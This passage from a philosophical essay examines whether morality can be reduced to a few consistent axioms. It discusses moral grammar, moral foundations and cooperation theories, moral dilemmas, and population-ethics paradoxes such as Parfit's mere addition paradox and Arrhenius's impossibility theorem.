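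Mikhail applies the rules to trolley problems, invented cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can throw a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In another, she can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. On Mikhail's account, the mind first describes the act by putting the events in order, working out what causes what, marking each effect as good or bad, and inferring which effects the agent intends. Then it applies the rules. At the switch, the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty, so the man's death is a side effect and the principle of double effect permits the act. On the footbridge, the plan would fail without the man. Pushing him is a battery that the bystander intends as a means, so the first condition fails and the act is forbidden. Most people judge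 the two cases this way, although both acts kill one person to save five.

This is a success for descriptive reduction, since two short rules sort a large class of cases roughly as people do. But the fit is looser than the pair of cases suggests, because people's judgements shift very little when experimenters change only whether a death is a means or a side effect. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, lists other features that experiments have found to matter, including whether the agent acts or merely fails to act, whether she touches the victim, and how the victim is related to her. Accounting for each of these requires a new rule or a change to an old one, which makes the description longer.

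The two rules also don't apply to the neighbour's store, since taking food is not a battery. Mikhail's fuller system adds other rules, including a duty to rescue. Even if it covered every case, it might have too many rules to count as elegant. The rules of English syntax are integrated and children master them without instruction, yet a standard reference grammar of English runs to more than 1,800 pages. So the machine view could be right about the mind even if morality can't be reduced to a few axioms.

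### Competing mechanisms

The philosopher Shaun Nichols has supplied much of the evidence for the kludge view. In one experiment, he and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. They asked one group whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and more than four in five said no. Another group read about Bill, a man in the same universe who burns down his house and kills his wife and children to be with his secretary. Nearly three quarters of this group said Bill was fully responsible.

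According to Stich, Nichols concludes that people have inconsistent intuitions about responsibility, and tentatively attributes these intuitions to several mechanisms. These include one for working out what other people are thinking, others that produce emotions such as anger, and a set of less emotional processes that may include the principle that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. Stich adds that if this is right, people may have no moral competence of the kind speakers have in their language.

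The experiment does not quite establish that. Different people answered the two questions, so no participant contradicted herself. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have given each answer when asked that question alone, but someone who saw both questions together might have withdrawn one of her answers. Defenders of moral grammar can also use the linguist's distinction between competence and performance. A speaker may reject a long, complicated sentence that her own grammar allows because she loses track of it. Anger at Bill may likewise interfere with how people apply a standard they hold. The findings are good evidence that separate mechanisms influence moral judgements, but weaker evidence that no consistent set of rules underlies those judgements.

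### Rules people learn

Chandra Sripada and Stich proposed a model in 2006 in which innate machinery handles rules that come from outside. Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, summarise the facts the model has to explain. All human societies have norms and punish people who break them. Normal children know some norms by age three to five and adopt those of the group around them, whatever their ancestry. The variation among adults of different cultures is dramatic, and children already show much of it by age nine.

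The model has two main parts. An acquisition mechanism identifies which kinds of behaviour people nearby punish and infers the rule behind the punishment. An execution mechanism stores the rules, detects breaches, and makes people want to comply and to punish those who do not, as ends in themselves. Acquisition is automatic, so a child cannot decide to leave a rule out.

Suppose a girl in the woman's village sees a neighbour beat a boy for taking grain, and later sees her aunts shun a man who let his brother go hungry. She learns a rule from each episode and will feel motivated to follow both, but the simple version of the model has no step that checks whether the two rules can conflict. Her mind would therefore have one well-organised system for learning and applying norms, even though the norms themselves were not well organised.

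The model changes the support for premise 2. The evolutionary argument traces several dispositions to different kinds of relationship, but selection may instead have favoured a general capacity to learn whatever rules the group enforces. Stich (2008), in *Some Questions About The Evolution of Morality*, points out that rules about food, sex, rank and the disposal of the dead are as widespread as rules about returning favours. He therefore finds it implausible that reciprocity should be central to an account of how morality evolved. A learned system of norms could exist alongside older feelings for relatives and friends. Stich's model links norms to emotions and allows for judgements from conscious reasoning.

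Nichols's work on etiquette suggests how emotion affects which rules last. He compared manners from a sixteenth-century handbook by Erasmus with present-day ones, and found that rules against disgusting behaviour were more likely to have survived. People find such rules easier to notice and remember, so they pass them on more reliably. Nichols argues that distress at suffering likewise gives moral rules against causing pain an advantage over rules whose breach provokes no emotion.

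On this account, a rule can spread without helping anyone reproduce. Disgust probably existed long before table manners, and distress at another's pain arguably existed before morality. Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, compares such cases to a flea circus. Fleas will toss a tiny ball back and forth if the trainer coats it with a chemical they instinctively push away, though selection never favoured playing ball. He thinks morality as a whole is a similar by-product of capacities that evolved for other purposes.

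If he is right, premise 1 is true only of the materials of morality. The conclusion about axioms might still follow, because how easily people remember a rule doesn't depend on whether it is consistent with other rules. But a society, unlike a genome, contains judges, priests and teachers who notice when two rules conflict and try to reconcile them. A morality shaped largely by culture could therefore be more coherent than one that natural selection alone produced.

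The variety of learned norms also raises doubt about whether moral rules form a distinct class that axioms could describe. From the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his followers asked children what would happen if a teacher declared that there was no rule against some misdeed. Children typically said that hitting would still be wrong but that talking out of turn would be all right. On this view, moral rules apply everywhere, do not depend on authority and concern harm, justice or rights. Kelly and Stich argue that the pattern does not hold outside the usual schoolroom examples. In a study by Kelly, Stich and others, about half of the participants accepted the whipping of a drunken sailor on a ship 300 years ago, but far fewer accepted it today. So people do not always treat rules against harm as valid at all times. Anyone who wants to reduce morality to axioms must first decide which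 judgements the axioms have to fit, and it seems that the way people distinguish between rules may not settle this.

### How many parts?

Several psychologists accept that morality has parts and try to count them. The best-known attempt is moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed and which usually lists five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, which examines the theory's questionnaire measures, explains that the theory treats these as innate modules that evolved to solve different problems of survival. Culture and upbringing affect how far each one develops in a person.

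The list has not always had five foundations. Haidt and Craig Joseph began with four in 2004, and Haidt later added liberty as a sixth. In 2023 a team that included Haidt used questionnaires from 25 populations to argue that fairness is two foundations, equality and proportionality. In an experiment by Peter DeScioli and colleagues, one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a sum of money. That player thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal division fairer. A single foundation can therefore include two principles that conflict, and self-interest may decide which one a person uses.

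Questionnaires can show that people's answers fall into groups, but not that each group has its own mechanism. In 2023 Frederic Hopp and colleagues looked for the moral foundations by scanning 64 people's brains while they judged short descriptions of wrongdoing. All the foundations engaged regions that people use to think about other minds, but finer patterns of activity differed enough for a computer to tell one foundation from another. These results fit a shared system with specialised parts. They also fit a single system with different inputs, since reading about treason and reading about filth would presumably produce different patterns even if one mechanism made both judgements.

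Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, object that the five foundations have no principled basis. The list has no separate place for helping kin, returning favours, bravery or property. Curry and colleagues derive their own list from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others do. Game theory distinguishes zero-sum interactions, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, from interactions where everyone can gain by cooperating. The cooperative interactions come in several kinds, each with its own solution. Curry and colleagues call morality the collection of these solutions and predict that people everywhere will regard seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as good.

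To test this, they used ethnographies, the descriptions of societies that anthropologists write after living in them. They sampled 60 societies from six regions, chosen to limit the number that had copied from one another. Their search produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the three researchers read every paragraph for signs that people regarded any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader who did not know the hypothesis then coded the relevant paragraphs, and all three discussed their differences until they agreed. In 961 of the 962 final observations, people regarded the behaviour as good.

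| Behaviour | Positive observations | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 |

The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft as a display of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good. In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the search to 256 societies, using a computer to count morally relevant words. They again found most of the seven values in most societies.

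These studies are strong evidence against the idea that moral codes vary without limit. The figure of 961 out of 962 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coders counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. In the first round of coding, they agreed poorly on fairness, mainly because the third reader included ordinary sharing, and evidence of fairness remained in only nine societies. A society may still hold a value that its ethnography doesn't mention. Anthropologists had not written these accounts to test the theory, and the researchers found more of the seven values in societies with more text.

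The study's most important limit for the question of axioms is that it recorded whether people approved of each behaviour but could not measure how strongly. The researchers had the impression that family came before group in some societies and after it in others. They also found 18 passages in which two of the values conflicted, half of them between family and group. The philosopher David Wong, commenting on the study, gives an example from ancient China. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi told sons to follow righteousness rather than their fathers. Both men could have accepted all seven values. Like Ross's seven prima facie duties, the values are reasons in favour of an act, but they don't settle what to do when two of them conflict.

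Critics also doubt that the list is complete. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust, which the sanctity foundation covers. In another comment on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom finds it implausible that people who condemn a man for having sex with a pig are upset because he cooperates badly. Curry and colleagues reply that sexual rules may solve problems of cooperation over mates, and that such an act might be shameful because it suggests that a man cannot attract a partner. They suggest that the Hindu ban on killing cows may exist because people see cows as family, symbols of the group, creatures to whom they owe gratitude, or signs of status. With seven kinds of cooperation available, it is rather easy to find one that fits any rule. Such cases are weak evidence for the theory unless it specifies in advance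 which explanation applies.

### One template of harm

The psychologist Kurt Gray rejects the separate foundations. In his theory of dyadic morality, all moral judgement follows one template, in which an agent intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. The more clearly an act seems to fit this template, the more immoral people think it is. On this view, people condemn disloyalty and impurity because they perceive them as harmful, so separate mechanisms are unnecessary.

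The obvious counterexamples to the theory are wrongs without victims. In five studies from 2014, Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward found that people perceive victims even in acts that look harmless to an outsider, and that thinking of such acts brings harm to mind. In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues examined responses to a famous story in which a brother and sister have sex once, in secret and with no ill effects. They found that many participants who condemned the pair did not believe the act was harmless. Gray and Samantha Pratt defended the theory again in a 2025 review, arguing that people across cultures and political camps share a concern with harm but see it in different things.

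Some of this evidence also fits the opposite order of events. A person may condemn an act out of disgust and then imagine a victim because she thinks wrongs must have one, so that the perceived harm is at least partly a result of the judgement rather than its basis. Prinz raises a different difficulty. War, torture, corporal punishment and painful initiations are widespread, and among the Ilongot of the Philippines a boy became a man by taking the head of an innocent person from another village. Prinz concludes that any universal rule against harm would have to exempt whatever harms each society accepts, and would therefore be empty.

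That goes too far. People generally expect a reason from someone who hits a stranger but not from someone who whistles, so harm does seem to have special standing, even where custom excuses much of it. But Prinz's examples do show that the template settles little. A conservative who thinks burning a flag harms the nation and a liberal who sees only burning cloth share the template but reach different verdicts. To work as an axiom, the template would need an account of who can be a victim, what counts as harm and which harms are excused. That account could reintroduce most of the complexity of people's judgements.

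### One ideal and several shortcuts

Levine and colleagues offer another way to unify morality. They start from contractualism, a family of philosophical theories that says the right arrangement is one the people affected would agree to. Actual negotiation takes time and effort, and the other party may be absent, so people use shortcuts that usually lead to roughly the same result. Their theory is "resource-rational" because it assumes that a sensible mind balances the accuracy of an answer against the effort of finding it.

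They use the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, to illustrate what people would agree to. In simple two-person cases, it selects the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. If the first receives x tokens, the product is

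x · 2(10 − x)

This is largest when x is 5, so they gain $5 and $10. A utilitarian who counted dollars as well-being would give all ten tokens to the second person, because the total would then be $20 instead of $15. The first person would have no reason to accept that. Levine and colleagues think dividing the tokens equally is also closer to what most people consider fair.

One kind of shortcut replaces the process of bargaining. A person can imagine what the other party would say, which is called virtual bargaining, or follow past agreements. The other kind makes the terms more general, so that nobody has to bargain over each case. People can agree on how much weight each will give to the other's welfare, then choose whatever produces the greatest weighted total. Or they can agree on a rule about actions, such as "do not take things without asking". Judgements that look utilitarian and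 judgements that look Kantian would thus both approximate the same ideal.

In one experiment that Levine and colleagues describe, a person can earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour cannot be reached. Participants thought this permissible if the painter gave the neighbour a big enough share of the money, as we would expect if they were asking what the neighbour would have accepted. Models that used only a fixed property rule or only a welfare calculation predicted these judgements less well.

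The woman at the store cannot ask her neighbour either. The rule forbids her to take the food, but she may think that if the neighbour could see her brother, he would let her have a day's food in return for twice as much after the harvest. The rule and this imagined agreement are both shortcuts that approximate the same ideal, yet one forbids what the other permits. So the theory can explain clashes between moral judgements without supposing that people have several ultimate values. It also suggests how to resolve them. She could treat the rule as a rough guide and follow the imagined agreement when she has good reason to trust it.

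This is a more promising reduction of morality than the harm template, because the ideal ranks options instead of only naming what matters. But the complete description is still fairly long, because it has to specify how much bargaining power each side has, what each loses if talks fail, and when a person uses which shortcut. Even how much weight people give each other's welfare depends on the setting. A kindergarten teacher gives his pupils' needs much more weight at school than when he visits his parents during the holidays.

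Levine and colleagues' account also does not explain why people condemn victimless acts or admire private virtues such as prudence. It has trouble explaining why many people think it wrong for a worker to be given terrible conditions that he accepts because he has nothing better, even though he gains by the bargain. It also excludes the sense of duty to provide for one's children, which Levine and colleagues think probably evolved without any negotiation. Kinship is one side of the woman's dilemma. If special concern for a brother has a similar source, even this ambitious attempt at unification needs a separate disposition towards relatives, which is part of what premise 2 claims.

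### One function does not imply one principle

Haidt, Curry and Levine largely agree that morality serves cooperation. *Hand over Heart Primes Moral Judgments and Behavior* quotes Haidt and Selin Kesebir's definition of moral systems as things that "suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible". If everything in morality serves cooperation, it may seem that one principle about cooperation should generate all of it.

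That inference confuses unity of function with unity of content. The function of moral judgement is the effect that explains why people have it. Its content is the verdicts people reach and the considerations behind them. Traffic rules all exist to get people where they are going safely, but that purpose doesn't determine whether people should drive on the left or the right. A driver who crosses an empty junction at a red light breaks a rule without defeating its purpose. The proxies Yudkowsky describes are related to selection's single criterion as traffic rules are to safe travel.

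Curry and colleagues come close to turning the function into a principle. They suggest that cooperative behaviour seems bad only when it gets in the way of a larger form of cooperation, and that the test is always whether an act promotes cooperation. If people judged by that test, it would be a one-line axiom. In a further comment on their study, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban object that saving five people is a larger form of cooperation than sparing one, yet most people judge it wrong to push the man off the footbridge. People also say they would be more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, but they judge the two acts equally wrong.

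Curry and colleagues answer that evolved strategies for cooperation should resemble conditional rules rather than open-ended calculations of results, and that such rules will sometimes produce bad outcomes. This is a reasonable defence of cooperation as the function of morality, but it means that "promote cooperation" no longer predicts people's verdicts, because a person can follow the rules when breaking them would serve cooperation better. The principle also wouldn't help the woman at the store, because feeding a brother and respecting a neighbour's property are both forms of cooperation, and the theory provides no common scale for comparing them.

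The opposite inference, from many mechanisms to many principles, is no safer. When people judge an object's size by looking at it and feeling it at the same time, sight and touch can disagree. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks found that a short formula closely predicted people's combined estimates. The formula averages the estimates from the two senses, giving more weight to the more reliable one. Nobody has found a comparable formula for moral judgement in general, but having separate moral mechanisms does not rule one out.

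## When moral principles conflict and when they contradict each other

According to premise 3, the verdicts of people's moral dispositions sometimes clash. A clash can be a conflict or a contradiction. Two principles conflict in a situation when nobody can satisfy both, as when the woman ought to feed her brother and ought not to steal. Principles contradict each other when there is no situation in which they can all be true. A person can hold conflicting principles without being mistaken, but anyone who holds contradictory principles must be wrong about at least one of them.

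### From two promises to a contradiction

Suppose the woman has promised to take her brother to the doctor on the next day the doctor visits, and has promised her neighbour to help with his harvest on the first dry day. Both turn out to be Tuesday, and each job takes all day. Let a be taking her brother to the doctor and b be helping with the harvest. An argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* then leads to a contradiction:

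1. She ought to do a.
2. She ought to do b.
3. She cannot do both a and b.
4. If she ought to do a and ought to do b, then she ought to do both.
5. So she ought to do both (from 1, 2 and 4).
6. If she ought to do something, then she can do it.
7. So it is not the case that she ought to do both (from 3 and 6).

Lines 5 and 7 cannot both be true. Lines 1 to 3 only describe her predicament, so the contradiction follows only if we also accept lines 4 and 6, which are general assumptions about "ought". Philosophers call line 4 the agglomeration principle and line 6 "ought implies can".

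Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration in his essay *Ethical Consistency* (1965). In his view, each promise binds the woman separately, and she has no further duty to be in two places at once. But this means giving up a principle that people use all the time. If she ought to bring the seed and ought to bring the tools, it seems to follow that she ought to bring both. One could restrict the principle to things a person can do together, but that looks ad hoc without some other reason for it.

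E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg kept agglomeration and denied that "ought" implies "can". This is somewhat plausible, since people do say that a bankrupt ought to repay his creditors. But it means that people can be morally required to do the impossible, and such a requirement doesn't help the woman on Tuesday morning.

The remaining way to avoid the contradiction is to deny line 1 or line 2. On this view, one of the promises no longer binds her, or binds her less than the other, so she has only one duty. Kant, Ross and the utilitarian John Stuart Mill all assumed that a good theory would resolve conflicts this way. Anyone who takes this view has to explain why she still owes the other person an apology. The simplest explanation is that breaking a promise for a good reason creates a new duty to make up for it.

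Another derivation uses neither agglomeration nor "ought implies can". If a person ought to do something, it seems that she also ought to do whatever that necessarily involves. Going to the doctor necessarily involves not helping with the harvest, so if the woman ought to go, she ought not to help. But she promised to help, so helping is both required and forbidden. Anyone who holds that both promises remain in force has to accept that result or deny that an obligation to do something extends to what it necessarily involves.

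That step has odd consequences. Nobody can nurse an injured man unless he is injured, yet nobody ought to see to it that he is injured. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the assumptions of this second derivation harder to give up than those of the first. It also reports Lemmon's view that a logic of duty would be left with only truisms and paradoxes if it let an act be both required and forbidden.

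### Marcus's test for consistent rules

The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that dilemmas of this kind are real but do not show that anyone's principles are inconsistent. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all the circumstances that arise there. In her example of a simple card game, two players each turn up a card, and the rules are that black beats red and high beats low. If one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, the two rules give different winners. But the cards might fall in an order where this never happens, so the rules are consistent. The woman's promises are consistent too, because the doctor might have come on a wet day.

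Her test shows that conflict alone does not prove inconsistency, but it is very easy to pass. "If you have a brother, feed him" and "if you have a brother, never feed him" are consistent by this definition, since nobody would break either rule in a world without brothers. An axiom set has to meet the stricter standard of never implying opposite verdicts on the same act, whatever the facts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a defence lawyer who has a duty to keep her client's secrets and a duty to tell the court if he lies under oath. She could fulfil both duties in a world where clients never lie, but this does not help her with a client who does. Greenspan (1983) explains how Marcus still meant her view to guide action. In her view, the moral code includes a second-order principle, one about how to handle the other principles, which tells people to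 avoid situations where they conflict. The woman could have promised the neighbour a dry day on which the doctor was not visiting. But she could not control her brother's illness or the empty larder, so the principle would not have spared her the dilemma at the neighbour's store.

Premise 3 therefore supports less than it may appear to. If selection gave people a concern for kin and a respect for agreements, the two will sometimes conflict, but that is no more a contradiction than being both hungry and tired. Williams similarly thought that moral conflicts were more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs cannot both be true has a reason to doubt at least one of them, but she goes on having two desires even when she discovers that she cannot satisfy both. His example was Agamemnon, who in the Greek story ought to lead the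 expedition to Troy and ought not to kill his daughter, but cannot do both. Even if he does what is best, the obligation he has overridden remains, and he has reason to regret overriding it.

### Ross's duties as a consistent theory

Ross's seven prima facie duties show how a theory can contain several basic principles and still be consistent by the stricter standard. "Keeping a promise counts in favour of an act" and "relieving suffering counts in favour of an act" are always both true, even when they favour different acts. The woman has two prima facie duties, but at most one of them is her duty all things considered. Line 1 or line 2 is therefore false, and the derivation from the two promises fails.

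Ross avoided contradiction by not ranking the duties in his theory. A fixed order, in which each duty always overrides those below it, would have turned his list into a short set of axioms, but he thought no such order was credible because the stakes vary. Preventing harm matters more than keeping a promise when a man who is out of his mind asks for his weapons back. If it always mattered more, the woman would have to break her promise to her brother to spare the neighbour a blister.

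A fixed order of principles would also fail when the conflict arises from a single principle. In the standard example, from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard in a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. The duty to protect one's children applies equally to both, so ranking it against other principles would not settle which child to save.

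Philosophers who deny that there are genuine dilemmas answer that Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other. People accept such a duty in less terrible cases. If two strangers are drowning and a swimmer can reach only one, few would say he does wrong whichever he saves. This answer preserves consistency, though Marcus held that guilt could still be appropriate.

Without a ranking, Ross's theory is consistent but incomplete as a guide to action. Particularists are more sceptical still, and deny that a feature such as a promise must always count in the same direction.

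### Values with no common measure

A utilitarian would say that Ross should have looked for a common measure of how much each duty matters and then compared the totals. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a reason to think that no such measure exists. *The Fragmentation of Value* (1979) distinguishes five sources of value: obligations to particular people and institutions, rights that everyone has, effects on everyone's welfare, achievements worth pursuing for their own sake, such as art and science, and commitment to one's own projects.

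Nagel held that these values come from different points of view. The woman's obligation to her brother depends on her being his sister. Concern for total welfare arises when she looks at the village from outside and sees herself as one inhabitant among many. He saw no reason why values with such different origins should all fit on one scale. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* summarises his argument as saying that some conflicts between values may have no resolution, because the sources of value cannot always be compared. He thought people could often still make a reasonable decision by judgement, without a general principle to justify it.

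Williams distinguished several claims that the word "incommensurable" can express. He accepted that no single currency exists in which people can settle every conflict of values, but he rejected the much stronger claim that nobody can ever settle such a conflict rationally. Agamemnon's case illustrates why he rejected a single currency. If the expedition and the daughter were amounts of the same thing, the larger amount would make up for the smaller, and it would be hard to see what Agamemnon had lost by choosing it.

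Monists, who think that there is ultimately one kind of value, have replies to both philosophers. People do compare values of different kinds when the amounts are far apart. Almost everyone would break a trivial promise to save a life, and almost nobody would break a solemn one to save a stranger five minutes. If people can compare values in these extreme cases, it is odd to say that the values are not comparable. A swimmer who saves one stranger and loses another will regret the death he could not prevent, even though both lives have the same kind of value. One life does not make up for another, so a regret like Agamemnon's does not prove that values differ in kind.

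Pluralists can answer with cases where the two claims are closely matched. Suppose the woman thinks neither that she should favour her brother nor that she should favour the neighbour. If the two claims were exactly equal, one extra loaf for her brother would make his claim greater. But the loaf probably wouldn't change her mind, so the claims do not seem to be equal, and yet neither is greater. The monist can reply that she is unsure how the claims compare, and that a loaf is too small to remove her doubt. It is difficult to think of a case that would decide between these explanations.

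The dispute matters less than one might expect for whether axioms are possible. If a person can rank a finite list of options from best to worst, we can always assign the options numbers that match her ranking, whether or not it rests on a single kind of value. The numbers would only record the ranking, and the rule that generates them might be very long. If she cannot rank every pair, her values have gaps. A set of axioms can leave those questions open, though it will then cover fewer cases. She has not contradicted herself either way.

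### The mere addition paradox

Moral judgements contradict each other only if they could not all be true under any circumstances. The British philosopher Derek Parfit found a famous set of such judgements in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), when he compared populations of different sizes. In this version, a welfare level above zero means a life is worth living.

| Population | Members | Average welfare | Total welfare |
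|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 10 people at 10 | 10 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 people at 10, another 10 at 4 | 7 | 140 |
| B | 20 people at 8 | 8 | 160 |

Many people find all three of these judgements plausible:

1. A+ is not worse than A. The original ten are exactly as well off as before, and the others have lives worth living.
2. B is better than A+. The two are the same size, and B has more welfare in total, a higher average and no inequality.
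3. A is better than B. Everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B, and B makes up for this only in numbers.

Any two of these judgements are consistent, but all three together contradict each other if "better than" is transitive, meaning that if one thing is better than a second and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. A is better than B and B is better than A+, so A must be better than A+. But the first judgement is that A+ is not worse than A. The woman's two promises would have been compatible in different weather, whereas no change in circumstances would remove this contradiction, because the judgements already specify every fact they depend on.

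Someone might give up the third judgement, since 20 people at 8 do not sound much worse than 10 people at 10. But the same steps can then be applied to B, by adding 20 people at a lower level and levelling everyone out at 6.4. If each round doubles the population and cuts welfare by a fifth, then after 20 rounds there are about 10.5 million people, each with a welfare of about 0.12. Anyone who accepts every step has to accept that this population is better than A. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

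*Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) describes a computer check of the paradox, so the contradiction does not come from a mistake in informal reasoning. It encodes the judgements in a logic of obligation, where calling one outcome better than another means roughly that the first is permitted and the second forbidden when those are the options. Given a transitive ranking of possible worlds, an automated prover derived a contradiction under the usual definition of "best". Without transitivity, a second program found a model with three possible worlds in which all the judgements held.

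### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

The easiest judgement to doubt is that mere addition never makes things worse. In comments to the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, Parfit himself wrote that most people find it easy to believe that A+ is worse than A if the extra lives are only just worth living. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, showed that rejecting this judgement does not solve the problem. He considered theories that rank populations only by people's welfare, and asked them to meet six conditions:

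- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, then the first is better.
- **Addition.** If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing ones, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- **Minimal priority.** For some number n, adding n people with excellent lives and one person with a slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 people whose lives are barely worth living.
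- **No Repugnant Conclusion.**
- **No Sadistic Conclusion.** It is never better to add people with bad lives than to add people with good ones.
- **No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.** An unequal population is never better than an equal one of the same size with a higher average.

Arrhenius also assumes that the ranking is transitive and complete. A ranking is complete if, for any two populations, one is better or they are equally good. He proves that no such ranking meets all six conditions. His proof is general, but one can follow the steps with particular numbers. Let a life at welfare level 100 be excellent, and let lives at levels 1 to 4 be barely worth living. Suppose ten excellent lives are enough both to satisfy the priority condition and to be at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. If it takes more than ten, the same steps work with larger populations.

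| Population | Members | Why it is at least as good as the next one |
|---|---|---|
| V | 2,020 people at 2 | It is equal, and its average is 2 against 1.98 |
| W | 20 people at 100, 2,000 at 1 | Starting from the same 20, it adds good lives and X adds a bad one |
| X | 20 people at 100, 1 at −1 | Starting from the same 10, it adds 10 excellent lives and one slightly bad one |
| Y | 10 people at 100, 11 at 4 | See below |
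| Z | 10 people at 100, 2,010 at 3 | |

Showing that Z is no better than Y takes a few more steps. Ten people at 100 on their own are at least as good as 2,020 people at 4, because otherwise the Repugnant Conclusion would follow. Those 2,020 people are at least as good as Z, which is unequal and has an average of only 3.48, so the ten on their own are also at least as good as Z. If Y were worse than Z, it would also be worse than the ten on their own, which means that adding 11 people at 4 to the ten would make things worse. By the addition condition, adding 2,010 people at 3 instead would be at least as bad, so Z would be no better than Y, which contradicts the assumption that Y is worse.

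By transitivity, V is at least as good as Z. But V and Z are the same size, and everyone in Z is better off than anyone in V, so by dominance Z is better than V, a contradiction.

The theorem proves that these attractive conditions cannot all hold, but not which one is false. Consistent axiom sets for ranking populations still exist. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of their members' welfare, is a very elegant one. It meets five of the conditions but implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

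Rival theories avoid that conclusion but imply another. Average utilitarianism makes A+ worse than A, so it blocks the mere addition paradox at the first step, as *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) notes. But suppose the world contains one person with a welfare of 100. Adding two people at 1 lowers the average to 34, while adding one person at −1 lowers it to 49.5, so the theory prefers adding the miserable life to adding the two good ones, which is called the Sadistic Conclusion.

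Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before summing. With a critical level of 7, A scores 30, B scores 20 and A+ scores 0, so A still ranks highest. But adding the ten people at 4 lowers the total by 30, while adding one person at −1 lowers it by only 8, so the theory ranks the second addition as better. A theory that always gives priority to the worst-off person avoids these results but fails the priority condition, because no number of excellent lives could outweigh one slightly bad one.

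So adopting a consistent set of axioms means giving up at least one judgement that most people would like to keep. This is more relevant to premise 5, the claim that reflection cannot remove the clashes without giving up values people would keep, than to premise 3. The conditions concern welfare, equality and numbers, not kin or exchange partners. Ancestral people never had to choose between a handful of excellent lives and two thousand poor ones, so it would be rash to assume that natural selection directly produced the contradiction.

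### Giving up transitivity or completeness

The American philosopher Larry Temkin proposed in 1987 that "better than" need not be transitive, because which considerations matter may depend on what we are comparing. When we compare A+ with B, where the same number of people are all equally well off, inequality counts against A+. It may not count against A+ when we compare A+ with A, because the inequality comes only from adding people whose lives are worth living. If so, the three judgements can all be true.

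The computer experiments suggest that we need not abandon transitivity altogether. According to *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL*, it is enough to require that no chain of strictly better options leads back to its starting point. The paradox meets this weaker requirement if A+ and A are equally good. A is then better than B, B is better than A+, and no option is better than A, so someone with all three available could choose A.

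The experiments also produced a solution in which strict betterness is transitive but equal goodness is not. It works only if each population can correspond to several possible worlds. If A, A+ and B are each a single outcome, the solution fails, because the derivation of the paradox used only strict betterness.

Even the first weakening causes a problem when choices come one at a time. Someone who starts with A would be willing to exchange it for A+, because A+ is no worse. She would then pay a little to move to B, and a little more to move from B to A. She would have A again but less money, and would be willing to repeat the cycle. Defenders of Temkin's view can say that she should look ahead and refuse the first exchange, but then she needs a reason to refuse an option she thinks is just as good.

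If we give up completeness but keep transitivity, some populations can be neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. The three judgements still cannot all be true, because if A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+. But we can accept a weaker third judgement, that B is not better than A. A person could then say that B is better than A+, but that A cannot be ranked against either of them. This avoids the first step towards the Repugnant Conclusion without claiming that A is better than B.

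The philosopher Ruth Chang describes the relation between such options as parity, a fourth possibility beside better, worse and equal. Parity is not transitive, so each population in a long series could be on a par with the next while the first is better than the last. Chang's *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* says the advantage of parity is that a large gain in numbers can still make up for a small loss in quality at each stage.

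Arrhenius grants that his 2000 proof assumes completeness, meaning that any two populations can be ranked, but he doubts that rejecting this assumption solves the problem. Liberty and welfare may plausibly have no common measure, as Nagel and Williams thought, but it is harder to see why two populations could not be ranked when only welfare matters and any person's welfare can be compared with any other's. If someone objects that liberty matters too, Arrhenius can stipulate that the populations are equally free. He also reports having proved another theorem without assuming completeness.

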